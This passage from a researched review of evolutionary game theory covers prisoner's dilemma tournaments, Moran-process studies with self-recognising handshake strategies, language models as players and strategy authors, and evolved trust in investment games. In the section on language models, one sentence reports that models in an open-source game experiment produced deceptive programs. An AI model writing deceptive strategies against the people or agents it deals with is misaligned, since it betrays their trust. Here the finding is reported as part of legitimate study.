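| 15 | DBS | Hand-designed | 2.739 |
| 16 | k42r | Hand-designed | 2.735 |

Omega tit for tat adds a way to break out of alternating defections. Gradual punishes each new defection with a longer run of defections than the last, then cooperates twice.

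The evolved lookup table kept its first place with dozens of older programs in the field, although more than three quarters of the players still came from the library. Its lead over Omega tit for tat fell from 0.114 points a move in the earlier tournament of 176 players to 0.016. The unfamiliar opponents may explain some of that drop, but the match lengths and some of the library strategies had also changed.

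### Adding noise

When each move had a 1 percent chance of being flipped, the 63 original entries cooperated on 65 percent of their moves, down from 75 percent. The new winner cooperated on 61 percent of its moves and tit for tat on 70 percent. k42r came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

Some of the old programs did better with noise in the field of 272. The best original entry came sixteenth without noise (k42r), fifth with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent noise. Knight and colleagues suggest that some entrants had written more complex programs than Axelrod's cooperative, error-free tournament required, and that the extra complexity became useful when mistakes happened. They also point out that a noisy rerun is unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the noise.

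### What winning strategies have in common

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested strategies in thousands of randomly drawn fields rather than one. Each field had between 3 and 195 of the library's strategies, which played up to 200 moves per match. Each field then played again with noise, with a random ending, and with both, for about 45,600 tournaments in all.

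The table gives each strategy's median place on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so 0.01 means about second out of 100. A dash means the strategy was not among the best 15. The last three columns cover only tournaments in which the chance of error per move and the chance of the match ending after each move are both at most 10 percent.

| Strategy | Fixed length | Noise | Random ending | Both |
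|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-state automaton, trained with noise | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 16-state automaton, trained without noise | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.000 | – |
| Lookup table with opening moves | 0.011 | – | 0.049 | – |
| DBS | 0.071 | 0.000 | – | – |

The automaton trained with noise was the only strategy in the top four of all four lists. As in Harper and colleagues' tournaments, it lost little performance when there were no errors, and the lookup table dropped out of the top 15 when there were errors. The last column covers only 117 tournaments. DBS's median of 0 shows that it won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered. The paper concludes that it won all of them, but that doesn't follow from the median.

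The three researchers then looked for features that the best strategies shared, and revised the advice that Axelrod had drawn from his own tournaments:

| Axelrod | Glynatsi, Knight and Harper |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Be nice | Be nice if there is no noise or the games are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Punish readily in short matches, and be generous when there is noise |
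| Don't be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| | Adapt to the field |

They use "a little envy" to mean exploiting weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones, as Harper and colleagues' trained strategies did. Press and Dyson's strategies try to exploit everybody, which may be why they rarely finish near the top.

The last piece of advice is to cooperate about as often as the average player in the field, as the winner usually did. Tit for tat does this automatically because it copies its opponents, which may help explain its early success. But a player who cooperated at random with the same average frequency would do badly. Matching the average is therefore more likely a by-product of responding well to each opponent than a way to win.

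The evidence for generosity is mixed. Winners of noisy tournaments often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had exploited them. Across all strategies, however, those more willing to cooperate after being exploited tended to rank lower in every type of tournament. The correlation with a worse rank was 0.23 without noise and 0.34 with it. Many forgiving strategies in the library may be weak in other ways, and comparing existing strategies cannot show whether forgiveness itself lowers their rank.

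### When the population changes one player at a time

All these tournaments had fixed fields. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, a study that appeared in a journal the following year, let successful strategies spread by means of the *Moran process*. At each step of the process:

1. Every player plays every other.
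2. The program picks one player to copy, and a player with twice the total score is twice as likely to be picked.
3. It removes one player at random, and the copy takes the empty place.

There is no mutation, so the process ends when only one strategy is left.

For example, suppose one tit-for-tat player meets three players who always defect, in games of ten rounds. Tit for tat scores 27 points in total and each defector scores 34, so tit for tat is more likely to disappear than to gain a copy. If it gains a copy by chance, the two tit-for-tat players score 48 each against the defectors' 38, and tit for tat becomes more likely to spread than to shrink. Overall, the single tit-for-tat player takes over the population about 26 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a player with no advantage. A single defector among three tit-for-tat players takes over only about 16 percent of the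 time.

The study ran the process for all 13,366 pairs of 164 library strategies, in populations of 2 to 14. For each strategy, it measured how often a single copy took over a population of another strategy, and how often a population of the strategy held out against a single newcomer. With 14 players, the ranks were:

| Strategy | Origin | Taking over | Holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-state automaton | Trained for its own score | 1 | Below 16 |
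| Lookup table with opening moves | Trained for its own score | 3 | Below 16 |
| TF3 | Trained for the Moran process, with noise | 16 | 13 |
| TF2 | Trained for the Moran process | 30 | 3 |
| TF1 | Trained for the Moran process | 46 | 2 |
| Collective Strategy | Hand-designed | 23 | 1 |
| Always defect | Hand-designed | 101 | 102 |

A single copy of the 16-state automaton took over a population 21 percent of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. Invading a population resembles winning a tournament because nearly all of a newcomer's opponents use other strategies. Populations of the Collective Strategy resisted invasion 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a strategy with no advantage.

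Among small populations, changes in size had a large effect on the rankings. In a population of two, always defect ranked second because the two players meet only each other and the higher scorer is more likely to reproduce. With 14 players, defectors mostly meet other defectors once they start to spread, and always defect fell to the middle of the table. One of Press and Dyson's strategies fell from sixteenth to 145th in its ability to take over a population.

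### Evolved handshakes

The three strategies that best resist invasion all recognise their own copies by an opening signal, or *handshake*. The Collective Strategy has a hand-designed handshake, CD, while TF1 and TF2, both 16-state automata, evolved theirs. TF1 plays CCD and cooperates with opponents that open the same way, but retaliates if they defect later. TF2 plays CDD against a copy of itself and then cooperates.

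In a 200-round match, two copies of TF1 earn 1 point each in the third round instead of 3 and then cooperate, so each finishes with 598 points instead of 600. Against Grim, TF1's defection in round 3 ends all cooperation. If both defect from then on, TF1 earns 208 points and Grim 203.

A single Grim player among 13 copies of TF1 therefore scores 2,639 points, while each copy of TF1 scores 7,384, so Grim has very little chance of spreading. If Grim meets 13 players of a nice strategy, everyone cooperates and scores the same, and Grim takes over by luck one time in 14. Other nice strategies can replace a nice strategy trained for its own score in the same way.

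The handshake puts TF1 at a disadvantage when it is the newcomer. In a group with 13 Grim players, it scores 2,704 points while they score 7,403 each. This explains how TF1 can resist invasion almost perfectly but rank only 46th at invading.

The researchers trained TF1 and TF2 to take over a population as often as possible when they started as half of it. In TF1's population of 12, each copy met five other copies and six opponents, so recognising copies helped. In a tournament with one entry of each kind, there are no copies to recognise, and an early defection only provokes the others. The researchers conclude that the training goal caused the handshakes. They got similar strategies when they evolved lookup tables and other automata to resist newcomers.

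TF3 had the same kind of training goal but has no handshake. It was the only one of the three trained with noise, at 1 percent, and noise can disrupt a handshake. At that rate, two copies of TF1 would complete their three opening moves without an error only 94 percent of the time. TF3 also had fewer states and a smaller population, so noise may not be the only reason.

People had already used the same trick in tournaments. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a 2004 competition in which a team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries. Their programs recognised one another and colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places. With the evolved handshakes, no copy sacrifices its score for another, since all the copies benefit equally.

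A population of TF2 cooperates almost fully, but TF2 defects against most other strategies in the study, including those that would have cooperated. The study had no mutation, so no strategy could evolve to give the signal and then defect. TF1 is partly protected against a strategy that does this because it retaliates, but a hand-designed strategy called Handshake keeps cooperating with any strategy that passes its opening test.

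### Language models as players and authors

Recent experiments also include large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments in which small models chose each move, mostly against ten classic strategies. When a match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2 percent of its moves and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent and died out, because a 25 percent chance of another round is far too low for cooperation to be worthwhile. When the chance of ending was 10 percent, a hand-written program that guessed which of four types of opponent it faced grew from 2 players to 7, while GPT-4o mini reached 3 and Gemini stayed at 2. Each tournament ran only once, and much stronger models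 have since appeared.

Other researchers ask language models to write whole strategies in advance. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in words, which GPT-4o turned into Python programs. Most of the cooperative and neutral ones were close to tit for tat. The researchers started a Moran process with four players of each attitude. Aggressive players made up a third of the initial population, but without noise they took over in 4 to 19 percent of runs, depending on the model and the wording of the request. With 10 percent noise, this rose to 15 to 37 percent.

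Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and found similar results. Aggressive players won 2 to 27 percent of runs without noise and 14 to 40 percent with it. Results differed more between companies than between generations of models. The models' training data probably included a great deal about tit for tat, so their cooperative strategies are weak evidence that cooperation would evolve from a random start. The cooperation may not extend to larger groups either. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested strategies written by newer models in three games where the whole group shares the benefits of cooperation. When players copied high earners, larger groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games.

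In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let language models submit programs whose code the other players could read. The models produced cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive programs. In such a game, a program could recognise a copy of itself by reading the code, without using any moves for a handshake.

A language model can also do the mutation. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) evolves strategies for a capture-the-flag game by having a model rewrite a whole strategy file at a time, with instructions that range from tuning a few constants to designing a completely different algorithm. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that learn to play games. Neither evolved strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, but large rewrites might help there too, because Axelrod's populations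 needed several changes to improve on tit for tat, and a rewrite could make them in one step.

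## The investment game: what evolves when one player must trust first

In the prisoner's dilemma, either player can exploit the other, and either can make peace afterwards by cooperating. In the investment game, or trust game, only one player has to trust the other. Many relationships have this imbalance. For example, an employee who works extra hours in the hope of a bonus takes a risk that the employer does not share. Rieskamp and Todd (2006), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Strategies for Asymmetric Social Interactions*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies for the investment game. The strategies that made cooperation possible were quick to stop cooperating and never resumed.

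### The game played once

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, set out the standard version. Players A and B each start with 10. A may invest any part of that, and the experimenter triples the investment and passes it to B. B then returns as much of the tripled amount as she likes and keeps the rest:

| A invests | B receives | B returns | A ends with | B ends with |
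|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each unit that A invests adds two to the players' joint total, which can rise from 20 to 40. But if they play only once, B earns most by returning nothing. If A expects this, A invests nothing, and both end with 10.

People played differently in the experiment, where 32 pairs played for dollars and neither the other player nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice. Thirty of the 32 A players invested something, and five invested everything. On average, A players sent about $5.20 and got back about $4.70, a loss of about 50 cents.

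The Bs differed widely in how much they returned. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online summary of the experiment, 12 of the 28 Bs whose partners invested more than $1 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than A had sent. When 28 new pairs saw these results before playing, the As sent $5.36 on average and got back $6.46.

A replication in 2000 succeeded, according to the entry *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* in FORRT's catalogue of replications. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) quotes a survey by the economist Colin Camerer, which found that the return to trust in such experiments is usually around zero.

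### What repetition changes

Now suppose the same two players meet again with probability 0.99 after each period, so a game lasts 100 periods on average. A invests everything as long as B returns 67 percent of the 30 she receives, and never invests again if B returns less.

If B pays, A earns 20.1 each period and B earns 19.9, or about 1,990 over the expected 100 periods. If B keeps everything in the first period, she earns 40 once and then 10 in each later period, about 1,030 in all.

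The threat would work even if A asked for much more. If A demands a share y of the tripled investment, B can keep everything and earn 30 more than her endowments once, or pay and earn 30(1 − y) more in each of about 100 periods, which is 3,000(1 − y) in total. Paying is better for her as long as y is below 0.99, and A gains from investing whenever y is above one third. Equilibrium theory therefore does not predict what will happen, because almost any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium, and so can no investment at all.

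If A forgives, A has to ask for a smaller return. Suppose A stops investing for only k periods after a low return. A B who always keeps everything then gets the extra 30 once every k + 1 periods. If we ignore the small chance that the game ends, returning y is better for B only if y is less than k/(k + 1). One period of punishment can enforce returns below half, and two periods can enforce returns below two thirds. All-or-none strategies face the same limits in the donation game. An equal split requires a return of two thirds, so A would have to stop investing for more than two periods to enforce it.

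### Strategies for each role

Rieskamp and Todd represented strategies as finite automata. B can return anything from 0 to 100 percent, so an automaton with a separate transition for every amount would be unwieldy. They instead gave each automaton an *aspiration level*, a threshold that sorts the other player's moves into two classes. An automaton playing A classifies a return at or above its level as reciprocity and a lower one as exploitation. An automaton playing B classifies investments as trust or distrust in the same way.

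The two roles need different automata. B moves second, so she can respond to A's first investment. If A invests nothing in a period, B has nothing to return and A learns nothing about her, so A's automaton has only one possible next state.

Before evolving anything, Rieskamp and Todd analysed a small hand-designed set. The table describes the six A strategies and gives the average payoffs per period, A's first, against three B strategies that return a constant share:

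| A's strategy | Rule | No-Return (0%) | Min-Return (34%) | Fair-Return (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-Invest | Invests nothing | 10.0, 10.0 | 10.0, 10.0 | 10.0, 10.0 |
| Min-Grim | Invests everything until a return below 34%, then nothing forever | 9.9, 10.3 | 10.2, 29.8 | 20.1, 19.9 |
| Fair-Grim | The same, with a threshold of 67% | 9.9, 10.3 | 10.0, 10.2 | 20.1, 19.9 |
| Punish-Once | Invests everything, but skips one period after a return below 34% | 5.0, 25.0 | 10.2, 29.8 | 20.1, 19.9 |
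| Booster | Starts at 50%, rises to 100% after a good return and drops back after a poor one | 5.0, 25.0 | 10.2, 29.7 | 20.0, 19.9 |
| Always-Invest | Invests everything | 0.0, 40.0 | 10.2, 29.8 | 20.1, 19.9 |

The other two B strategies return money only if A invests at least 90 percent of the endowment. Min-Reactive then returns 34 percent, the smallest whole percentage that leaves A better off than not investing, and Fair-Reactive returns 67 percent.

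They then looked for pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other. Nine of the 11 strategies appear in at least one such pair, so this test rules out only two. One of them is Always-Invest, because B's best reply to it is to keep everything.

Under a stricter test, a population that uses one combination of an A and a B strategy must be able to resist every alternative. None of the 30 combinations passes, because too many strategies earn exactly the same. Against Min-Return, for example, Min-Grim, Punish-Once and Always-Invest all earn 10.2.

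These ties break if players accidentally pick a random other strategy in 1 percent of games, because A then occasionally meets a B who keeps everything. Against a population of Min-Return players, Min-Grim then averages 10.25, Punish-Once 10.24 and Always-Invest 10.22. Min-Grim paired with Min-Return is the only stable combination under these conditions, and it gives B almost the whole surplus.

### Three evolutionary studies

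The genetic algorithm could search far more strategies than this set contains. Each of the 100 agents had two automata, one per role, each with at most two states. Investments and returns could be any multiple of 10 percent.

In each generation, every agent played 50 games in each role, against a different opponent each time, and its fitness was its average payoff per period. The program filled each place in the next generation by drawing six agents at random and copying the fittest. It then paired the copies, swapped a stretch of the string between partners in 80 percent of the pairs, and mutated about a third of the automata.

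Each run lasted 1,000 generations, followed by 200 generations of selection alone to remove unsuccessful mutants. The researchers did 100 runs for each game. For comparison, they evolved automata for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 40, 20, 10 and 0.

Two further studies changed one or more of these conditions:

| Study | Game | Cooperative runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Up to two states | Investment game | 19 |
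| | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 |
| 2. Up to four states | Investment game | 29 |
| | Prisoner's dilemma | 26 |
| 3. Simultaneous all-or-nothing choices | Investment game | 14 |
| | Investment game with the payoffs made symmetric | 0 |

### Two states: trust comes and goes

In the first study, the investment-game populations quickly settled on Never-Invest and No-Return, and often stayed there for hundreds of generations. Some then switched abruptly to full investment, which could also last a long time before the population fell back.

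After 1,000 generations, 81 of the 100 populations were not investing. In the other 19, A invested everything and earned about 12, while B earned about 28. In all 19, the predominant A strategy was Min-Grim, with an average threshold of 33 percent. In 14 of them, the B strategy returned 40 percent every time, the smallest multiple of 10 percent that gives A a profit. The B strategies in the other five behaved almost identically.

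The figure of 19 is a snapshot, since populations move in and out of trust. Rieskamp and Todd also followed a single population for 100,000 generations, checking it every 100, and found it cooperative in 28.7 percent of the checks.

The theoretical paper *Trust is bound to emerge (In the repeated Trust Game)* also studies automata in a repeated trust game, but penalizes complex automata. It finds that when players keep switching to the best reply, the cooperative equilibrium is the only stable set. Constant mutation may explain why Rieskamp and Todd's populations spent so much more time without trust, because it keeps producing As who invest unconditionally, and a B who returns nothing profits from them.

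The two researchers had expected strategies like tit for tat to evolve, and were surprised to find no cooperation at all in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs they used are somewhat unfavourable to cooperation. Players who take turns exploiting each other earn 40 + 0 each over two rounds, the same as two cooperators, so the game does not meet Axelrod's second condition.

But the payoffs do not rule out reciprocity. In a population of defectors, two tit-for-tat players who meet in one of their 50 games average about 10.1 a round, while the defectors average about 10.0.

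The genetic algorithm may have been the main obstacle. It mutated a third of the automata in every generation, and Ioannou found that high mutation rates strongly favoured always defect. It also used crossover, which can break up tit-for-tat automata. The gap between 19 and 0 may therefore depend on these settings as well as on the two games.

### Why the evolved investors do not forgive

Min-Grim's advantage is that it tests a stranger very cheaply. Take a population in which nobody invests and most Bs would keep everything, but a few would return 40 percent. An A who never invests earns 10 a period. Each investing strategy gains 2 a period from a B who returns, and they differ only in what they lose to a B who keeps:

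| A's strategy | Loss per period to a B who keeps | Share of returning Bs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Min-Grim | 0.1 | 5% |
| Punish-Once | 5 | 71% |
| Always-Invest | 10 | 83% |

Min-Grim loses 10 to an exploiter once and then stops investing. Over a game of 100 periods, that is an average loss of only 0.1 a period, so Min-Grim can spread even when fewer than one B in ten is trustworthy. Punish-Once keeps investing with the same exploiter, so it needs a large majority of trustworthy Bs to spread.

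Min-Grim in turn makes returning worthwhile for B, who earns about 28 a period against it by returning 40 percent but only 10.3 by keeping everything.

The same arithmetic suggests why trust collapses again. Once every B returns 40 percent, Min-Grim and Always-Invest earn the same, so Always-Invest can become more common by chance, as unused replies can in Hourigan and Eck's nice populations. Bs who keep everything can then spread, and once they do, As do best by not investing.

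Rieskamp and Todd explain Min-Grim by what happens after one player exploits the other. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 40 while the other gets 0. The defector can then apologise by cooperating while the other retaliates, which reverses those payoffs. Each player has then earned 40 over two rounds, the same as if both had cooperated throughout.

In the investment game, a B who has kept everything cannot restart cooperation on her own. If A stops investing, B has nothing to return, so A cannot tell whether B has decided to return 40 percent or even 100 percent. Cooperation can resume only if A, who has already lost 10, risks another 10. B could then compensate A by returning more than usual, but A has to invest before finding out whether B will.

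For this reason, Rieskamp and Todd conclude that cooperation is more fragile in an asymmetric relationship. It breaks down after one exploitation, and the player who caused the breakdown cannot repair it.

Their simulations support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. Automata in these populations never made mistakes in single moves, so a B who returned 40 percent in one period almost always did so in the next. A lost money by forgiving Bs who always kept the money, and hardly ever gained anything by forgiving.

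Accidental low returns would hurt Min-Grim more than Punish-Once. If B accidentally returned too little in 1 percent of periods, Min-Grim would cooperate for only about 50 periods on average in a 100-period game, while Punish-Once would lose about one extra period per accident. A one-period punishment would also be enough to deter a B who has to return only 40 percent. In Lindgren's populations, accidental errors favoured strategies that punished for a limited time. None of these three studies tested whether they would do the same in the investment game.

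### Why the split is so unequal

The evolved B players took about 18 of the 20 points of surplus, even though the rules don't give B more than A. Fair-Grim, which requires an equal split, never became common.

If every B returns 70 percent, Fair-Grim and Min-Grim behave identically, and Min-Grim can become more common by chance. A B who then returns only 40 percent still gets full investments from the Min-Grim players and earns 28 from each of them, instead of 19. As these Bs spread, Fair-Grim stops cooperating with them and earns about 10, while Min-Grim keeps investing and earns 12.

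Each A does better by accepting a low return than by refusing it, but all As would do better if they refused together. Rieskamp and Todd compare this to a public good that nobody has a reason to maintain, even though everybody benefits from it.

### More states help in one game only

The second study allowed automata up to four states, but results in the investment game changed little. Twenty-three runs were fully cooperative, and six were nearly cooperative, with A earning 12 and B earning 21. The increase from 19 to 29 cooperative runs could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10). All 23 fully cooperative populations again used Min-Grim, and their B players again returned 40 percent whenever A made a substantial investment.

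In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperative runs rose from 0 to 26, and none of them used tit for tat. Sixteen of the 18 different strategies that evolved opened by defecting, and seven exploited unconditional cooperators by continuing to defect as long as the opponent cooperated.

The most common strategy, which Rieskamp and Todd named Cautious TFT, defects in the first round and afterwards cooperates whenever the opponent has just cooperated. If the opponent keeps defecting, the strategy cooperates after at most four defections, which lets two copies start cooperating even though both defect at first.

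These strategies are the best evidence that evolved investors forgive less than evolved players of a symmetric game. Only two of the 18 had a state of permanent defection, while every fully cooperative investment-game population relied on one. The comparison is also fairer than the first study's, because this time cooperation evolved about equally often in both games.

Rieskamp and Todd suggest that extra states help only a player who can exploit the other. Player A in the investment game cannot take anything from B, so A gains nothing from a more complex strategy.

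### Removing the differences between the games

The investment game has different payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, and its players also move in turn and can choose any amount. In the third study, Rieskamp and Todd removed these last two differences by making both players choose at the same time, with A investing everything or nothing and B returning a fixed share or nothing.

Cooperation evolved in 14 runs, which is not significantly different from the 19 in the first study. Min-Grim was the A strategy in 13 of the 14. The order of moves probably mattered so little because the B strategies that usually evolved return the same share regardless of what A has just done.

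They then made the payoffs symmetric too. The only change was in what happens when B returns money although A has not invested:

| | B returns | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 12, 28 | 0, 40 |
| **A does not invest** (asymmetric) | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| **A does not invest** (symmetric) | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

With this change, each player ranks the four outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. All 100 runs ended without investment, like the first study's prisoner's dilemma. Rieskamp and Todd conclude that the asymmetric payoffs, rather than the order of moves or the range of choices, make the investment game distinctive.

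That conclusion fits the numbers, but the third study does not confirm their explanation for it. They point out that the new payoff lets B make a peace offering. If this had made cooperation easier to restore, more runs should have ended in cooperation, but none did.

The change also gave A a new temptation to stop investing while B is still returning. In the asymmetric game, A loses 2 points by not investing. In the symmetric game, an A who stops while B is still returning earns 40 points instead of 12, and would need 14 periods of cooperation to earn the same extra 28. This temptation may well have outweighed the peace offering. Testing the explanation would require a game in which B can make a costly gesture but A cannot exploit her.

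### How people play the repeated game

People share some of the evolved strategies' unwillingness to go back. In *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions* (Engle-Warnick and Slonim, 2006), people played a simpler trust game with a 0.8 chance of another round. Each player started a round with 40 cents. A could keep the money or send it to B. If A sent it, B could keep $1.20 and leave A with nothing, or split the money so that each had 60 cents.

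The two economists then searched 18 automata for the smallest set that reproduced the As' play move for move. They ended up with only Grim, which matched 72 percent of the As' games in one group of sessions and 67 percent in another. Its fit improved as players gained experience, from 65 percent in the first ten games to 74 percent in the last ten.

These percentages overstate the evidence for Grim. An automaton that always sends also matches 61 percent of the games in the first group, because Bs often gave As nothing to punish. The regressions are more informative. The odds that A would send the money fell by about 98 percent if B had kept it in any earlier round of the game, and by a further 42 percent if B had kept it in the most recent round. The As therefore reacted mainly to whether B had ever exploited them, as Grim does, and much less to how recently.

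Engle-Warnick and Slonim also note that A has no equivalent of tit for tat in this game. If A sends nothing in a round, B makes no move that A could copy in the next.

*Social Heuristics* (Todd, Rieskamp and Gigerenzer, 2008) describes an experiment in which people were more patient. Players could invest any amount, and each period had an 87.5 percent chance of being followed by another. The A players invested everything in 47 percent of periods.

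The rule that best predicted their choices, Moderately-Grim, was right 65 percent of the time on data the researchers had not used to build it. It invests everything at the start and stops if the first return is below 34 percent. After a good start, it tolerates a single low return and stops only after two in a row. Like the evolved Min-Grim, it never resumes investing once it has stopped, but it is slower to stop. Real players have reason to be this patient, since a single low return may be a slip or a test.

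The Bs differed more from their evolved counterparts. The rule that best predicted their choices returned 70 percent of the tripled amount if A had invested at least 17 percent of the endowment, and nothing otherwise. It was right 52 percent of the time. An equal split was the most frequent outcome, though it occurred in only 19 percent of periods.

Rieskamp and Todd report that A players in this research earned an average of 15 per period and B players earned 19. The A players therefore got about a third of the surplus, compared with a tenth in the evolved populations.

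Concern for fairness is the most likely reason. Rieskamp (2003), the doctoral dissertation in which the evolutionary study first appeared, also reports an experiment that varied B's endowment. People returned a much larger share when both players had received an endowment than when only A had. B's endowment does not change how much B must return to keep A investing, but it does change what an equal split would be. The evolved agents could not have been motivated by fairness, because their fitness depended only on their own payoffs.

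## Trust between strangers: when partners change

Investors in Rieskamp and Todd's populations played with the same partner for about 100 periods, so a trustee who returned nothing lost many later investments. If the two meet only once, the investor has no way to punish the trustee. Trust between strangers therefore needs other support, and researchers have proposed information about the trustee, an option to leave the game, and interactions that begin among neighbours.

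### A single meeting

Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, simulated 500 agents who do not remember one another. The investor starts with 1 and either keeps it or invests a fixed part x, which triples. The trustee starts with nothing and either keeps the whole tripled sum or returns a fixed share r. Each agent has one rule for each role, so there are four possible strategies.

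Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle, in *Trust Among Strangers*, analyse the same game with x = 1 and r = 1/2. A player who takes each role half the time earns on average:

| | Trusts, returns | Trusts, keeps | Refuses, returns | Refuses, keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusts, returns** | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| **Trusts, keeps** | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| **Refuses, returns** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
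| **Refuses, keeps** | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Trust can collapse in two steps. When everyone invests and returns money, a player who invests but keeps the money earns 2.25 instead of 1.5, so keeping the money spreads. Once everyone invests but keeps the money, a player who refuses to invest earns 2 instead of 1.5, so refusing spreads too, and everyone ends up with 0.5.

In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, two agents at a time each played four others, and one then copied the other with a probability that rose steeply with the difference in their earnings. Averaged over 5,000 runs per setting, trust disappeared at every combination of x and r. With x = 1 and r = 1/2, it was gone after about 40 rounds of updating, when 85 percent of agents refused and kept, and the other 15 percent refused but would have returned.

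Bicchieri and colleagues instead let each strategy's share grow or shrink with its payoff, much as Lindgren did. They got nearly the same result, 88 and 12 percent, when the strategies started with equal shares.

The surviving 15 percent are weak evidence that selection favours trustworthiness, because a trustee's rule has no effect on earnings once nobody invests. Kumar and colleagues found the most trustworthiness, about 50 percent, when r was close to zero. But a trustee who returns almost nothing earns about as much as one who keeps everything, so selection between them was weak.

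### Why neighbours did not help

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can sometimes survive by clustering. Kumar and colleagues tested whether clustering also sustains trust by letting agents deal only with their neighbours on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices. Trust still died out, and the share of trustworthy agents rose by only about 5 percent.

They suggest that the asymmetry of the trust game is responsible. The payoff table shows one way this could work. In the prisoner's dilemma, clustered cooperators earn 3 points each and clustered defectors only 1. But in the trust game, clustered players who trust earn 1.5 each whether they return money or keep it, because returning money only moves it from one player to the other. Honest trustees therefore gain nothing as a group from being next to each other.

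Trust did survive in one case, on a *scale-free* network, where a few agents have very many links, if agents copied those with high total earnings regardless of how many links they had:

| x | r | Trusts, returns | Trusts, keeps | Refuses, returns | Refuses, keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | about 2% | about 45% | about 5% | about 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | about 15% | about 20% | about 25% | under 40% |

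I doubt this is a real advantage for trust. With x = 0.1, an investor can lose at most 0.1 in a game, while refusing earns 1. An agent with 50 links earns roughly ten times as much as one with five, whatever either does, so others mostly copy whichever rule the well-connected agents happen to have. The nearly even split between trusting and refusing at r = 0.8 is about what chance would produce. At r = 0.3, investors lose money even when the trustee returns the agreed share, since they get back only 0.09 of the 0.1 they sent. When agents took the number of links into account, trust disappeared on this network too.

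A little trust persisted in two further tests. One added a single "good samaritan" who always trusts and returns, and the other made copying much less sensitive to earnings. In the second, about 10 percent of agents trusted, but only about 1 percent both trusted and returned.

### Knowing the trustee's record

*Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust* (Manapat, Nowak and Rand, 2013) gives investors some probability of learning, before the game, what fraction the trustee will return. According to Manapat's summary, *The Evolution of Trust* (Prosocial World, 2013), cheating trustees are then caught often enough to make trustworthiness profitable. Once most trustees are trustworthy, investing is profitable even without information.

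A rough calculation shows how this works. Let the investment triple, and compare a trustee who always returns 40 percent with one who keeps everything. Informed investors deal only with the first. The trustee's average earnings per meeting, for each unit that an investor could send, are:

| Chance that the investor is informed | Uninformed investors refuse: returns / keeps | Uninformed investors trust: returns / keeps |
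|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 0 | 1.8 / 3 |
| 20% | 0.36 / 0 | 1.8 / 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 / 0 | 1.8 / 1.5 |

When 50 percent of investors are informed, trustees do better by returning money whatever the uninformed investors do. At 20 percent, the better choice depends on whether uninformed investors trust. If they refuse, only trustworthy trustees earn anything, so trustworthiness spreads. Uninformed investors then do well by trusting, but this makes it better for trustees to keep the money, and trust falls again. Manapat and colleagues found the same two outcomes. Their populations were fully trusting and trustworthy when information was common enough, and cycled endlessly between trust and distrust when it was somewhat rarer. During these cycles, a population's average behaviour can look stable even though individuals keep changing.

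The summary also proposes that people trust anonymous strangers today because human inclinations evolved where some information was usually available, and it reports that large online experiments supported the theory. The model allows for this, but it relies on trustees behaving the same way whether or not the investor knows their record. A trustee who could tell when the investor lacked this information would do better to keep the money then. *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution of Trust* (Manapat and Rand, 2012) had already extended the approach to late or inconsistent information, and trust could still evolve.

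### Reputation

Investors can also learn about a trustee from other investors. Bravo and Tamburino (2008) used an evolutionary algorithm to study the trust game with reputations in *The Evolution of Trust in Non-Simultaneous Exchange Situations*. Trust was likely to emerge only if agents could build a trustworthy reputation and news of their past behaviour spread widely enough. Trust was helped by both *direct reciprocity* (responding to how a partner has treated oneself) and *indirect reciprocity* (responding to how the partner has treated others), but indirect reciprocity had the stronger effect under most of the conditions they examined.

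One reason may be that shared news limits a dishonest trustee to very few victims. Suppose a trustee deals with 100 investors, who each invest 1 unless they know that the trustee has kept somebody's money:

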